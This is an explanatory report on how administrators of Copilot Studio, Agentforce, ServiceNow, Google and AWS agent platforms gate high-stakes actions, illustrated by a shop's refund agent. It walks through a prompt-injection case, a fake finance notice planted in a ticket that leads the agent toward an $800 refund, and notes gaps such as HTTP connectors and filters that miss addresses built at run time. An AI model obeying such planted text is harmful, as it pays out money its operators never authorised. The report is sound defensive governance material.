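# Administrator controls over high-stakes actions in enterprise agent platforms

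## What are enterprise agent platforms, and which agent actions need a gate?

An enterprise agent platform is a vendor's service for building, running and governing AI agents inside an organization. An agent is software in which a large language model chooses which tools to call to carry out a task. A chatbot that answers questions about a shop's returns policy only produces text, but an agent can also look up the order, refund it, correct the customer's record and send an email about it, if the company has connected it to the necessary systems. Microsoft, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) all sell such platforms, with various ways to limit what the agents may do. A gate is any point where an organization can refuse, hold or check an agent's action.

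### From a request to a tool call

An online shop might use a customer-service agent that reads support tickets and can issue refunds. The company has set a $500 limit on what the agent may refund on its own. A customer reports that an $80 pair of headphones arrived broken.

The language model cannot access the payment system directly. As AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains, a model affects the outside world only through an orchestrator, a program that runs tools based on the model's output. In the shop, the orchestrator gives the model the ticket, the agent's written instructions and a list of tools with descriptions. The model then produces a tool call, which is a request to run a function in another system with specific inputs. This first call is to the order-lookup tool, with the order number from the ticket. The orchestrator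 runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces a second call, to the refund tool, with the order number and the amount, 80. A third call emails the customer.

Tools reach other services through connectors, which are packaged links between the platform and a service such as a mail system or customer database. The model can only pick from the tools it has. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* for Copilot Studio states that the agent's author defines the available actions and that the agent does not create new ones on the spot. Which action the agent picks depends a good deal on how the author describes them. If an agent keeps choosing the wrong action, Microsoft advises its author to write fuller descriptions of the actions and their input fields, and to have the agent call fewer than 15 actions or topics in a row, because complex agents can struggle to run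 long sequences reliably. An author can also fix an input in advance if it is the same every time. The trouble with the $500 limit starts with the refund amount, which the model has to fill in because it differs from ticket to ticket.

### Administrators, makers, end users and vendors

Four parties influence what an agent does. One is the administrator, who sets policy for a whole organization or environment and may never see an individual agent. In Copilot Studio, for instance, administrators can block event triggers, which start an agent in response to an event, such as the creation of a new file or database row, without anyone typing a request.

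The maker, Microsoft's term for the person who builds an agent, picks its tools, writes its instructions and publishes it. Makers often have no security training. Moore (2026), in *Agents that are persistent*, gives the example of an HR specialist with no prior knowledge of workflows or agent architectures who builds an agent by describing an employee onboarding process in ordinary language. Other platforms divide the roles differently. ServiceNow's reference page for AI agents lists four roles, all variants of "admin" or "viewer", and the main admin role covers creating, changing and deleting the application's records. The person who builds an agent there may well hold the same role as the person who oversees it.

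The end user is whoever talks to the agent. An internal help desk's end users are employees, while the shop's are members of the public, whom the company has not vetted and who may benefit from a wrong refund.

The vendor chooses the platform's defaults and can change them. AWS, for example, offers a ready-made setup for running agents, which it calls a harness. Customers who keep its managed defaults get whichever model AWS currently recommends, plus built-in tools for tasks such as web retrieval and file access. In its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* for November 2026, AWS warns that these defaults can change and tells customers who need a fixed boundary to list the permitted tools individually.

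### The five vendors' products

Product names in this market change often, so an administrator looking for a setting may need both the old name and the new one.

**Microsoft** sells Copilot Studio (its name as of November 2026), in which makers build agents with little or no code. Since October 2026, these agents can have their own accounts, memory and triggers for recurring work, according to *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (Moore, 2026). A companion product, Agent 365, lets IT and security staff see the agents across their organization, including those from other companies. Microsoft (2026) reported that organizations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 between its launch in May 2026 and mid-November, but this figure doesn't show how many of them can move money or grant access.

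**Salesforce** sells Agentforce, whose agents work on the sales and service records that companies keep in Salesforce. *Salesforce Unveils 'Agentforce 360' at Dreamforce '25* (Martin, 2025) covered the release of the Agentforce 360 version, and the company was still using the Agentforce name in August 2026. That month it announced AIforce, which opens a customer's Salesforce data and workflows to "any agent" (Salesforce, 2026), including agents that run in other companies' products. A company that sets limits only on the agents it builds in Agentforce should therefore check what else can reach the same records.

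**ServiceNow** makes software for IT tickets, HR cases and similar workflows. Its documentation now uses the name "ServiceNow Otto AI agents" instead of Now Assist. ServiceNow describes Otto as unifying Now Assist, Moveworks and a product called AI Experience. The old name still appears in places. ServiceNow's *August 07 2026 Now Assist Suite release notes* (2026) have it in their title, even though they record an app's new name "as per Otto rebranding", and at least one system setting for the agents still has "nowassist" in its name.

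**Google** sells the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which absorbed the older Vertex AI on April 22, 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) still used that name for the platform on November 23. The platform includes a registry of agents and a gateway that controls the traffic to, from and between them. The name Gemini Enterprise alone refers to the product in which employees do their AI work.

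**AWS** sells Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services that developers use to host agents, connect them to tools and handle identity. An earlier product, Amazon Bedrock Agents, is now called Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic and stopped taking new customers on July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. In the first days of December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a service that turns a customer's policies into fixed rules for agents. It was in preview on December 3 (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*).

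### What makes an action high-stakes

Many tool calls need no gate. If the shop's agent checks whether a customer's own parcel has shipped, nothing changes and nobody learns anything they shouldn't. Some agents do little else. Live Nation's Venue Agent, for example, runs on Agentforce and answers fans' routine questions across 120 venue websites, according to Salesforce's *Dreamforce 2026 Media Resources* (2026).

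An action is high-stakes if it is hard to reverse, is costly, or affects people outside the conversation.

An email to a customer is hard to reverse because the company can apologize for it but can't unsend it. A change of delivery address is a borderline case. Staff can undo it only until the warehouse ships the parcel, so the same tool call may go from trivial to irreversible within hours.

A $5,000 refund on a $50 order is costly. A $20 goodwill refund is borderline because one hardly matters, but an agent that grants one on each of a thousand tickets pays out $20,000. The $500 limit on each call doesn't prevent this, since it doesn't cap the total.

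Granting access affects people outside the conversation. If an IT agent lets a contractor into the payroll folder, the employees whose salaries are in it had no part in the exchange and probably won't hear about it. Reading data is the borderline case. AWS says an uncontrolled service agent could look up one customer's data while handling another customer's session. The lookup changes no records, so a company could easily class it as harmless. It may be harmless if the agent is only checking internally for duplicate accounts, but not if the agent's reply includes a stranger's home address.

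These cases make it hard to sort tools into safe and dangerous ones. The refund tool is low-stakes at $20 and high-stakes at $5,000, so some calls will be handled wrongly whichever list a company puts it on. To tell these calls apart, a gate has to check their inputs, such as the refund amount.

How often an agent goes wrong also matters, but vendors' figures need care. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, argued at the company's conference in December 2026 that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops leaves about a 35% chance of success, which he considered too low for "high-stakes" work. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) lists moving money, booking flights and handling customer data as examples of such work. The exact figure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the whole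 job, with no chance to notice and correct it. Garman was also at the conference to introduce Greenlight.

The shop's agent does much shorter jobs. If a ticket takes five tool calls, the same error rate means about five tickets in every thousand will contain a mistake. Most of these mistakes will probably be minor, such as looking up the wrong order and having to repeat the lookup. The reason for a gate is that the mistake will occasionally be in the refund amount.

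### Why written instructions are not enough

The easiest way to impose the $500 limit is to write "Never refund more than $500" in the agent's instructions. This will work most of the time, but it fails as a safeguard because of prompt injection, in which an agent treats text planted in the data it reads as instructions. For example, a customer's ticket about a late delivery might end with a fake notice from the finance department stating that the limit for this order is now $5,000. A person would see that the notice is part of the customer's letter, but the model receives both the maker's instructions and the letter as a sequence of tokens, the small units of text it processes. AWS concedes that language models do not robustly distinguish commands from data. Planted text can also come from sources other than the user, such as a document or web page returned by a tool call. Ordinary product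 features can also place data and instructions close together. In Copilot Studio, the message that an event trigger sends to an agent can contain both the event data and the maker's instructions for handling it. AWS concludes that a company should treat the model as an untrusted actor and enforce its limits outside the model. AWS has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a product that does this, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product. A model can also hallucinate a wrong amount without an attack, and written instructions can't guarantee that it won't.

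### Where a gate can sit

A gate that does not depend on the model following its instructions can go in five places. Suppose the planted notice has worked and the agent will try to issue an $800 refund.

The earliest place for a gate is when someone builds the agent. An administrator can write a data policy, which controls which connectors makers may use and which they may combine. If the policy blocks the payment connector, the agent has no refund tool and the notice has no effect, but the agent also can't refund the customer with the broken headphones. A gate at this stage cannot depend on the refund amount, because the amount isn't known yet.

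Another place to set the limit is the account the agent acts under, called the run-as identity. Every call to the payment system runs with that account's permissions, so if the payment system caps the account at $500 per refund, the $800 call fails. This only works where the other system supports such a cap. Many permissions are coarser and either allow all refunds or none.

A gate can also sit at each tool call. A policy engine outside the model checks the call against fixed rules before anything runs (AWS writes its rules in a language called Cedar). It refuses the $800 call because the limit is $500. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such gate, Greenlight, which blocks tool calls that break a company's policies. A rule about amounts cannot establish whether the customer deserves the money, so the call would pass if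 the planted text asked for $480 instead.

A person may be able to catch that. An approval step stops execution until someone accepts or rejects the proposed action, and a supervisor who opens the ticket can read the notice and recognize that it is fake. But people are slow, and the shop bought an agent so that its staff would not have to read every ticket. AWS, arguing for automatic rules, warns of approval fatigue if human review becomes the main control. The shop could send only refunds above $500 to a supervisor, which would keep the workload down but let the $480 refund through again.

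The last place is the audit log, which a reviewer can check after the $800 refund has gone through but which can't stop it. If the platform recorded the ticket, the tool call and the amount, the reviewer can see them there. The shop can then try to get the money back and change the configuration before the next such ticket arrives. The log may also be the only way anyone finds out about the $480 refund that got past the other checks.

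## What can administrators forbid before an agent is published?

An administrator can keep a dangerous tool out of an agent entirely. In Copilot Studio, they do this with data policies, which are rules on connectors. These policies also cover the rest of Microsoft's Power Platform, a family of low-code tools that includes Power Apps (for business apps) and Power Automate (for automated workflows, or "flows").

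Microsoft states that a tenant, meaning one organization's whole account with Microsoft, has no data policies by default. Every connector is then available to every maker, according to Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities*. At the online shop, any maker with a login for the payment system could therefore give an agent a refund tool.

### Three groups of connectors

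To write a policy, an administrator names it, sorts the connectors into Business, Non-Business and Blocked groups, and chooses where it applies. No agent under the policy can use a Blocked connector. An agent can use connectors from Business or from Non-Business, but not from both. The names Business and Non-Business are only labels, so swapping the contents of the two groups would not change the policy's effect.

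The separation is meant to stop data from moving between services. Microsoft's *Connector classification* gives the example of a policy that puts SharePoint (which stores company documents) and Salesforce in Business, and Gmail in Non-Business. Makers can combine SharePoint with Salesforce, but can't combine either with Gmail. An agent with both SharePoint and Gmail could email internal documents to a stranger because of a maker's mistake or a planted instruction. Blocking Gmail would also prevent this, but then nobody could use it for anything else.

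This protection does not apply within a group. The shop's agent needs both the ticket system and the payment system, so their connectors have to go in the same group, and the fake notice from the finance department can still lead to a refund. A new policy also starts with all connectors in Non-Business, so it separates nothing unless an administrator moves some of them to another group.

Microsoft regularly adds connectors, and each policy assigns new ones to a default group. That group is Non-Business unless the administrator changes it, which Microsoft advises against. Blocked would be the more cautious setting for high-stakes actions, but Microsoft's *Troubleshoot data loss prevention policy enforcement for Copilot Studio* warns that blocking new connectors by default could cause outages, for example by cutting off agents that a company has already put on its website.

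### What a data policy can block

A website chat doesn't sound like a connector. But Microsoft represents many features of Copilot Studio as "virtual connectors", which Microsoft's *Data policies* describes as entries that administrators can control even though no ordinary programming interface lies behind them. This puts the main on/off switches for agents in the same list as the links to outside services:

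| What the administrator wants to prevent | Connector to block |
|---|---|
| Agents that people can use without signing in | Chat without Microsoft Entra ID authentication in Copilot Studio |
| Direct requests to web addresses | HTTP |
| Publishing to websites and mobile apps | Direct Line channels in Copilot Studio |
| Publishing to WhatsApp | WhatsApp channel in Copilot Studio |
| Using public websites as a source of knowledge | Knowledge source with public websites and data in Copilot Studio |
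| Starting agents by event triggers | Microsoft Copilot Studio |
| Using a particular service as a tool | The connector for that service |

New agents require users to sign in with a Microsoft work account, but a maker can select "No authentication", which lets anyone with the link chat with the agent. Blocking the first connector in the table removes this option. Blocking it is an easy decision for an internal help desk but a hard one for the shop, because the shop's customers have no company accounts. A separate authentication setting for agents was due in December 2025, according to a Microsoft notice reposted on itelio, an IT company's website. If an administrator uses both controls, anonymous chat works only if both allow it.

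The HTTP connector can offer a way around other blocks because it lets an agent send a request straight to a web address without a dedicated connector. If the shop blocks its payment connector but leaves HTTP open, a maker with the right credentials may still be able to reach the payment system. Blocking ordinary connectors also cuts off tools on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to language models, because Copilot Studio connects to those servers through Power Platform connectors.

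Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether administrators can stop makers from adding event triggers. Microsoft tells administrators to do this by blocking the connector called "Microsoft Copilot Studio", but its *Connector classification* page, as of April 2026, lists a connector of the same name among those that a data policy can't block. An administrator who depends on this block should test it by applying the policy to a test environment and trying to add a trigger there.

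### Limits within a connector

Blocking a whole connector often blocks too much. The shop might want an agent that looks up orders in a sales system but never changes them. Microsoft's *Connector action control* describes how to allow or block individual actions. In one example, an administrator allows a single action of the connector for GitHub, a service that stores program code, and blocks the rest. The administrator can also choose whether actions later added to the connector are allowed or blocked by default.

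Endpoint filtering limits which endpoints, such as websites, databases or mail servers, a connector can reach. For HTTP, the administrator writes an ordered list of address patterns, each marked Allow or Deny, and the last row covers every address not listed above it. The last row is set to Allow by default, so adding the shop's order system as an allowed address restricts nothing unless the administrator also changes that row to Deny.

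Even with a correct list, the filter checks only addresses that the maker fixed while building, not those that come from a variable or that the software assembles at run time, according to Microsoft's *Connector endpoint filtering (preview)*, which still described the feature as a preview in June 2026. In Microsoft's example, a flow stores the name of a database server in a variable, connects to the server and runs successfully without the rules ever being evaluated. The filter would presumably also miss an address that an agent fills in itself. It can therefore catch a maker's careless mistakes, but it gives little protection when a planted instruction directs an agent to a forbidden address.

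### What a data policy cannot express

The shop can't set its $500 limit with any of these rules. Each action rule has only two fields, one for the action's ID and one for "Allow" or "Block", so there is nowhere to enter an amount. The shop can remove the refund action, but if it doesn't, the policy allows a $5,000 refund as well as a $20 one.

One way around this is to put the limit in the tool. The shop's developers could build a connector that can only issue refunds of up to $500, and the administrator could block the other routes to the payment system. The shop's own code would then enforce the limit, and the data policy would only keep makers from bypassing it.

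Data policies can't block connectors that Microsoft considers essential, including Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and Dataverse, the Power Platform's own database. Action control doesn't work on them either, so an administrator can't use a data policy to let agents read Outlook mail but forbid them to send it. The administrator can put Outlook in a different group from the customer records, so that no agent can use both. For the shop, this would also stop the agent from telling customers that their refunds are on the way.

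Custom connectors, which an organization builds for itself, need their own rules. A shop might build one for a payment system that has no ready-made connector. A tenant-wide policy sorts custom connectors by address pattern, and the final pattern, which matches everything, is set to "Ignore" by default. Until an administrator writes a rule that covers the payment connector, makers can combine it with connectors from both the Business and Non-Business groups.

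A policy also can't apply to individual users, so an organization that trusts its developers more than its HR staff has to give the developers a separate environment. And a policy treats a test copy of the payment system the same as the real one if both use the same connector.

### Where a policy applies

Environments are separate containers for agents, apps and their data. A company might have one for experiments and another for agents in daily use. An administrator for the whole tenant can apply a policy to all environments, to a chosen list, or to all except a chosen list. The administrator of a single environment can write policies for it, but they can't override the tenant's policies.

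If a policy covers only a chosen list of environments, it doesn't apply to new ones that users create. By default, any user in the tenant can create additional environments, according to *Microsoft Power Platform*, a security baseline from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (as of January 2025). A policy for all environments, or for all except a few, covers new ones automatically. Microsoft recommends starting with a strict policy for all except a few environments, limited to Microsoft 365 and other standard services, and then writing looser policies for the excluded environments.

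Several policies can apply to one environment, and the most restrictive result applies. This can cause unintended blocks. For example, one policy might put the ticket and payment connectors in Business, while another puts the payment connector in Business and leaves the ticket connector in Non-Business. Each policy allows both connectors, but the shop's agent can't use them together because the second policy separates them. Microsoft advises having as few policies per environment as possible.

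### What happens when an agent breaks a policy

A maker who adds a blocked connector sees an error banner in Copilot Studio, and the Publish button becomes unavailable. The maker can download a spreadsheet that lists the policy and connector behind each violation and take it to an administrator. Administrators can add their contact address to the error messages, which is useful because a maker like the HR specialist from the previous section may not know what a data policy is.

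Policies also affect agents that are already running. When an administrator changes a policy, Power Platform passes the change to each environment, checks the agents there, suspends those that violate the policy and disables connections to blocked services. People who try to use a suspended agent see a message that begins "Sorry, something unexpected happened" and ends with an error code, so a customer of the shop would have no way to know that an administrator had stopped the agent on purpose.

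Microsoft describes enforcement in Copilot Studio as happening in real time, but it also says that a changed data policy usually takes up to an hour to have its full effect, and 24 hours in the most extreme cases. A new policy may therefore be too slow to stop an agent that is paying out wrong refunds. Administrators can also block a custom agent directly, a control that Microsoft (2025) announced at its Build conference.

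### The 2025 change in enforcement

Until early 2025, an organization's data policy did not apply to its agents unless an administrator turned on enforcement with typed commands. A Microsoft notice, reposted in cloudscout.one's *Upcoming updates to Data Loss Prevention policy enforcement* (2025), lists three levels of enforcement. "Disabled", the default, meant no checks. "Soft-Enabled" left published agents running but prevented updates to those that broke a policy. "Enabled" also applied the policy to running agents.

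Microsoft moved all tenants to full enforcement in stages between January and March 2025. It also disabled the command that had let administrators exempt individual agents, and moved the agents already exempted through the same stages as the rest.

This change closed a gap only for organizations that had already written a policy, because it made existing rules binding but added none. In a tenant without a policy, a maker can still use every connector even though enforcement is on.

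### Advanced connector policies

Microsoft plans to replace the three groups with advanced connector policies. Each policy is a single list of permitted connectors and actions, and it blocks everything else, including connectors that Microsoft adds later. The new policies drop the Business and Non-Business groups, which Microsoft's *Advanced connector policies (preview)* says weren't "deemed effective in policy management".

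Unlike the old policies, the new ones let an administrator block any connector or action in a Managed Environment (one with extra governance controls turned on), including those for Outlook and Dataverse. The shop could then let an agent read mail but not send it. However, the connectors that the old policies couldn't block start out on the permitted list, so turning on default deny doesn't by itself stop an agent from sending Outlook mail. An administrator also has to remove those connectors from the list or restrict their actions.

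Administrators still can't set limits on inputs, so they can't enforce the $500 cap. As of April 2026, they could block a whole MCP server but not individual tools on it. If one server offers both order lookup and refunds, the shop has to allow both or block both.

In the spring of 2026, the main gap was that the policies covered only certified connectors, which Microsoft has tested. Microsoft planned to cover custom and HTTP connectors later with a separate type of rule. It doesn't plan to add the virtual connectors for Copilot Studio, which are to get their own governance rules. An organization therefore needs the old policies alongside the new ones. If the two conflict, the stricter setting applies.

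This makes "ACP-only mode" risky. In this mode, Power Platform ignores all the old data policies in an environment, although they stay visible in the admin center. Going by Microsoft's description, an administrator who turned it on too early would lose the old blocks on HTTP requests, custom connectors and unauthenticated chat.

It is also unclear whether organizations can use the new policies yet. An early Microsoft release plan set general availability for August 2025, and Microsoft announced it in June 2026. A Microsoft notice reposted by itelio gives the date as June 4 and says that the policies are off until an administrator activates them. It still tells customers to keep the old policies for custom and HTTP connectors. But an update to the same notice, added by late June, says that the feature "has been disabled" and that a new date will follow, without giving a reason. An administrator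 should check that the feature is available in the admin center before designing anything around it.

### Limits on sharing and publishing

An agent with a refund tool is less worrying if only three supervisors can use it than if the whole company can. In a Managed Environment, administrators can stop makers from sharing agents with security groups and cap the number of people who may chat with each agent. They can also stop makers from adding colleagues as "editors", who can change and publish the agent.

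According to Microsoft, these limits don't remove access from anyone who already has it, and they apply only to agents that require users to sign in. An agent set to "No authentication" is exempt, so an administrator who wants to control sharing needs to block unauthenticated chat first.

Copilot Studio lite, a simpler version of Copilot Studio for building agents, has its own sharing control. itelio's *Org-Wide Sharing Control for Agents Built in Copilot Studio lite* describes a setting, due in October 2025, that lets administrators choose which makers can share an agent's link with the entire organization. By default, all makers can.

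Sharing an agent is most dangerous when it uses maker credentials, because everyone who can chat with it then acts through the maker's account. Microsoft's roadmap entry *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a feature that would prevent makers from sharing such agents. The feature was still in development in July 2026, with release planned for September.

Organizations can also have a person review agents before publication through an approval workflow in the Microsoft 365 admin center. Microsoft presents data policies as the step before this review, because the reviewer doesn't have to catch a connector that is already blocked. The reviewer can still check what a policy can't express, such as whether the refund tool rejects amounts above $500, or ask why an agent that answers questions about parking needs access to payroll.

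### The nearest equivalents on other platforms

The closest equivalents on AWS and Google Cloud are general controls over cloud accounts, which are older than the agent products. AWS service control policies set the maximum permissions that anyone in a group of accounts can have. Google Cloud's organization policies restrict how teams may set up and use its services. Both can keep a team from using a cloud service at all, but neither sorts connectors into groups that can't mix or covers a refund function in another company's payment system.

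To forbid an action before an agent is published, an administrator has to control the agent's list of tools. In AWS's harness, this means naming the permitted tools instead of keeping the managed defaults. Google's gateway acts only while an agent is running, so it doesn't limit what makers can build.

Salesforce and ServiceNow rely heavily on permissions and roles. A Salesforce administrator uses permission sets to decide which employees can build agents and which records and functions they can reach. A ServiceNow administrator can keep an employee from building agents by withholding the main admin role for AI agents. This limit is cruder than a data policy, because an employee given the role to build a harmless agent can also use it to build one that grants access to payroll.

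## With whose permissions does an agent act, and how narrowly can they be limited?

Whether an agent with a refund tool can complete a refund often depends on its run-as identity, the account whose permissions it uses. This account can belong to the end user, the agent's maker or the agent itself.

### Three accounts and three refunds

Suppose a junior employee at the online shop opens a ticket and starts the refund agent. The payment system caps refunds per account. The junior employee's cap is $100, and the agent's maker, who runs the support department, has a cap of $5,000. The shop has also created an account for the agent itself, with a cap of $500.

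| Account the agent uses | $80 for broken headphones | $300 for a broken television | $800 demanded by a planted notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The junior employee's | Paid | Refused | Refused |
| The maker's | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| The agent's own | Paid | Paid | Refused |

With the junior employee's account, the agent can do only what that employee could do by hand, so the customer with the broken television has to wait for a senior colleague. The protection also depends on who starts the agent. If the head of support opens the ticket with the planted notice, the agent has a $5,000 cap and pays out the $800. If the shop puts the agent on its website, the agent can't use the account of the person who starts it, because customers have no accounts in the payment system.

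When the agent runs on its maker's account, everyone who can start the agent gets the maker's $5,000 cap while using it. The payment system also records the head of support as the person who issued every refund.

The agent's own account has the same cap whoever starts the agent, so it enforces the shop's $500 limit outside the model. But it also lets the junior employee, whose own cap is $100, issue refunds of up to $500 through the agent. The shop therefore has to decide separately who may start the agent.

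### ServiceNow: who may start an agent, and what it may then do

ServiceNow has separate settings for who can invoke an agent and what the agent can do. An access control list (ACL) determines which roles (named bundles of permissions) a user needs to invoke an agent. It does not limit what the agent can do once invoked, though ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated on September 1, 2026, warns that people often assume it does.

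In AI Agent Studio, where customers build agents, a list can admit users with at least one of the specified roles (the default), anyone who is signed in, or everyone, including guests. AI Agent Studio doesn't offer a type of rule that no other rule can override, so an administrator who wants one has to write it in the platform's general table of access controls.

If an agent has no access list, who can use it depends on when the customer's copy of ServiceNow, called an instance, was first activated. Instances first activated on the Australia release deny everyone access. Older instances keep the earlier, permissive rule, even after an upgrade, until an administrator opts in to the new one. AI Agent Studio shows a warning about agents without a list.

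In ServiceNow, the run-as setting determines what an agent can do. By default, the agent runs as a "dynamic user", with the identity and roles of whoever started it. It can instead run as an "AI user", a dedicated account with fixed roles. ServiceNow advises using the dynamic user unless there is a specific need for an AI user, such as when an agent needs more privileges than the people who start it.

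Role filtering, which ServiceNow called role masking in 2025, reduces the risk when a user with broad permissions starts an agent. The agent's builder lists approved roles, and the agent receives only the user's roles that are on the list. For example, a head of support may have roles for refunds, HR cases and user administration. If the list contains only the refund role, a planted instruction to create an administrator account fails. The filter can't add a role that the user lacks, so a junior employee without the refund role can't issue refunds through the agent.

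Role filtering is safer than using the person's full permissions or a fixed account, because the agent can do only what the user is allowed to do and the builder has approved. If the shop's payment system could combine caps in the same way, the agent would have a $100 cap when the junior employee started it and a $500 cap when the head of support did. However, role filtering works only on whole roles and depends on the builder choosing a short list. It doesn't apply to AI users, so an administrator has to assign them fewer roles instead.

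### How permissions pass down a chain

A ServiceNow workflow can call several agents, and each agent can call tools. Each workflow and each agent has its own run-as setting. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, from September 2025, the platform checks each component's access control list against the identity of its caller. If the check passes, the component runs under its own run-as identity, and the platform checks the next component's list against that identity. Tools always run as dynamic users, so they take on the identity of the agent that called them.

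Suppose that the shop handles refunds in ServiceNow and that the junior employee, who doesn't have the refund role, starts a workflow for damaged goods:

1. The workflow's list admits all support staff, so the employee passes. The workflow runs as a dynamic user, which means it still has the employee's identity.
2. The refund agent's list also admits support staff, so the employee passes again. This agent runs as an AI user that has the refund role.
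3. The refund tool's list requires the refund role. The platform checks the AI user, which has it, and the refund goes through.

The last list that applied to the employee was the agent's, so an employee without the refund role could still cause a refund. An administrator who looked only at the tool's list would miss this. If the workflow had also run as an AI user, the only check on the employee would have been at the start of the workflow. To find out who can trigger an action, an administrator has to trace the chain back to the point where the identity changes.

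The lists can also block legitimate work. The person who starts an agent, or the relevant AI user, must satisfy the lists of all the agent's components, including those the current job doesn't need. If someone adds a payroll tool to the refund agent, junior employees may no longer be able to use the agent for refunds. The quickest fixes are to loosen the payroll tool's list or to run the agent as a powerful AI user, but both give the agent's users more access. Moving the payroll tool to another agent avoids this.

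### Maker credentials in Copilot Studio

A tool in Copilot Studio can run with end-user or maker credentials. With end-user credentials, the agent asks the user to sign in to the connected service, and the tool then runs with that user's data access. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio doesn't store these credentials, and users can revoke the permission after they finish talking to the agent.

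Makers sometimes have an understandable reason to use their own credentials. Duffy (2026), a maker writing on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, had read-only access to data in ServiceNow and wanted colleagues to get answers from it through an agent. The solution was to change the tool's "credentials to use" setting to "maker-provided credentials". This may be harmless if the tool only reads data that the whole company could already see. But the same change on the shop's refund tool would give every user the maker's $5,000 cap.

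It isn't clear which kind of credentials a new tool uses by default. In a security post that lists maker credentials among ten common misconfigurations, Microsoft (2026) calls maker authentication the default for "certain tools", but says two paragraphs later that tools use end-user credentials by default. Most likely, end-user credentials are the general default and some tools are exceptions. Duffy had to select maker credentials by hand, which fits this reading. Microsoft doesn't name the exceptions in the post, so a maker should check the setting on each tool.

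According to Microsoft's current documentation, both kinds of credentials are available by default, so a maker can switch a refund tool to maker credentials unless an administrator has prevented it. An automatic security scan warns the maker, who can go ahead anyway.

To prevent this, an administrator can go to the environment's or environment group's settings in the Power Platform admin center and leave only end-user credentials selected under "Control maker credential options". The restriction also covers Power Automate flows that an agent uses as tools, and it rules out any other stored credentials, such as API keys (passwords that programs use). If the environment belongs to a group, the group's setting applies, so nobody can make an exception for a single environment.

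The change affects new and existing agents, and Microsoft says it might take a minute to spread, which is much faster than a change to a data policy. If the shop discovered that its agent was paying out refunds under the maker's account, this setting could stop the refunds quickly. It would also disrupt every other agent in the environment that used maker credentials. Their users would have to sign in to each connected service, and agents triggered by a schedule or an event would fail because nobody is there to sign in. The shop's public website agent would also fail, since its customers can't sign in to the payment system. A company that needs such agents could put them in a separate environment and block maker credentials in the others.

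Microsoft postponed this switch at least twice. It first announced general availability for September 19, 2025, and a later notice reposted by itelio gave October 30. In July 2026, a roadmap entry by Microsoft (2026) still listed the switch as "in development". A further notice from Microsoft then set the date at August 25, 2026. According to all three notices, the block is off by default, so an organization that has never opened this setting still permits maker credentials.

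Copilot Studio agents can also have accounts of their own. Tech Jacks Solutions' *How to Secure Microsoft Copilot Studio Agents* (2026) names Entra Agent ID as the identity layer for these agents. Entra is the Microsoft service that holds an organization's accounts and checks sign-ins, and the guide recommends enforcing policies with Entra's Conditional Access rules. However, an agent with an Entra identity may still run tools under an end user's or maker's account, because the switch for maker credentials lists only those two sources of credentials.

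### Salesforce: an account that serves every customer

In Agentforce, an agent's type determines whose identity its flows and custom code run under. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* explains that an employee-facing agent runs them as the employee who typed the request, while a service agent, which talks to a company's customers, runs them under its own identity. The shop's website agent would be a service agent.

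Such an agent has a user record, a profile and permission sets, like a human user of Salesforce. Administrators use them to control its access to objects (types of record, such as contacts or support cases) and to individual fields. Salesforce's *Build Secure and Compliant AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that answers business partners' questions and opens support cases. The agent can read, but not edit, knowledge articles and four contact fields (first name, last name, email address and account), so it can't change anyone's email address, whatever a partner types. It can read and write five fields of a case: contact, subject, description, priority and status.

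Field permissions can be very narrow, but they don't limit the values that an agent writes. If the shop's agent may write to a refund-amount field, the permission allows 5,000 as well as 80. Field permissions also don't separate one customer from another. The website agent uses the same account for everyone, so that account must be able to read every customer's orders.

Salesforce divides actions into public and private ones. A public action, such as answering a question about the returns policy, can run without checking who the user is. A private action reads nonpublic data or does something sensitive, such as changing a record, and should be open only to customers whose identity the agent has verified.

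In Salesforce's example of a private action, a shopper asks about an order, and the agent emails a one-time password to the shopper's address. If the shopper enters it correctly, Agentforce stores the ID of the matching contact record in a variable named VerifiedCustomerId. The order-lookup action takes the customer's ID from this variable and only the order number from the conversation. It looks for that number only among the contact's orders, so it finds nothing if the shopper gives a stranger's order number.

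This works only if the ID never comes from the conversation. If the model could fill it in, a shopper might persuade the agent to use another customer's ID. The developer also has to build the check into each private action, because the agent's account would otherwise permit the lookup. The check doesn't help against the fake notice from the finance department if it concerns the customer's own order.

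### AWS: from shared roles to an identity for each agent

On AWS, programs get their permissions from roles in Identity and Access Management (IAM), the service that controls access to a customer's cloud resources. Companies have often let several agents or other programs share one role. An attacker who takes over one of them can then reach everything the shared role allows.

AWS's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* (2025) describes a service that gives each agent a unique identity, which administrators can manage centrally. The service checks who may invoke the agent separately from what the agent may access. To access another service on a user's behalf, the agent can obtain a token, a temporary digital pass. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity on Amazon ECS* covers the case where the user must first authorize the agent to access their resources. An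 agent with such a token resembles a Copilot Studio agent with end-user credentials.

Access to an agent can depend on two policies. In an example from AWS, a software company hosts an agent that its clients call from their own AWS accounts. Before allowing a call, AWS evaluates both the policy attached to the agent and the policy in the client's account. In November 2026, AWS added resource control policies for AgentCore, which set limits for a whole organization, a unit of it or a single account. These limits also apply to requests from outside the organization. The policies can check details of the caller's token, such as who issued it. The shop could refuse every call to its AgentCore gateways unless the token came from its own sign-in system. Like ServiceNow's access control lists, such a rule affects who gets access, and the agent's role still determines what the agent can then do.

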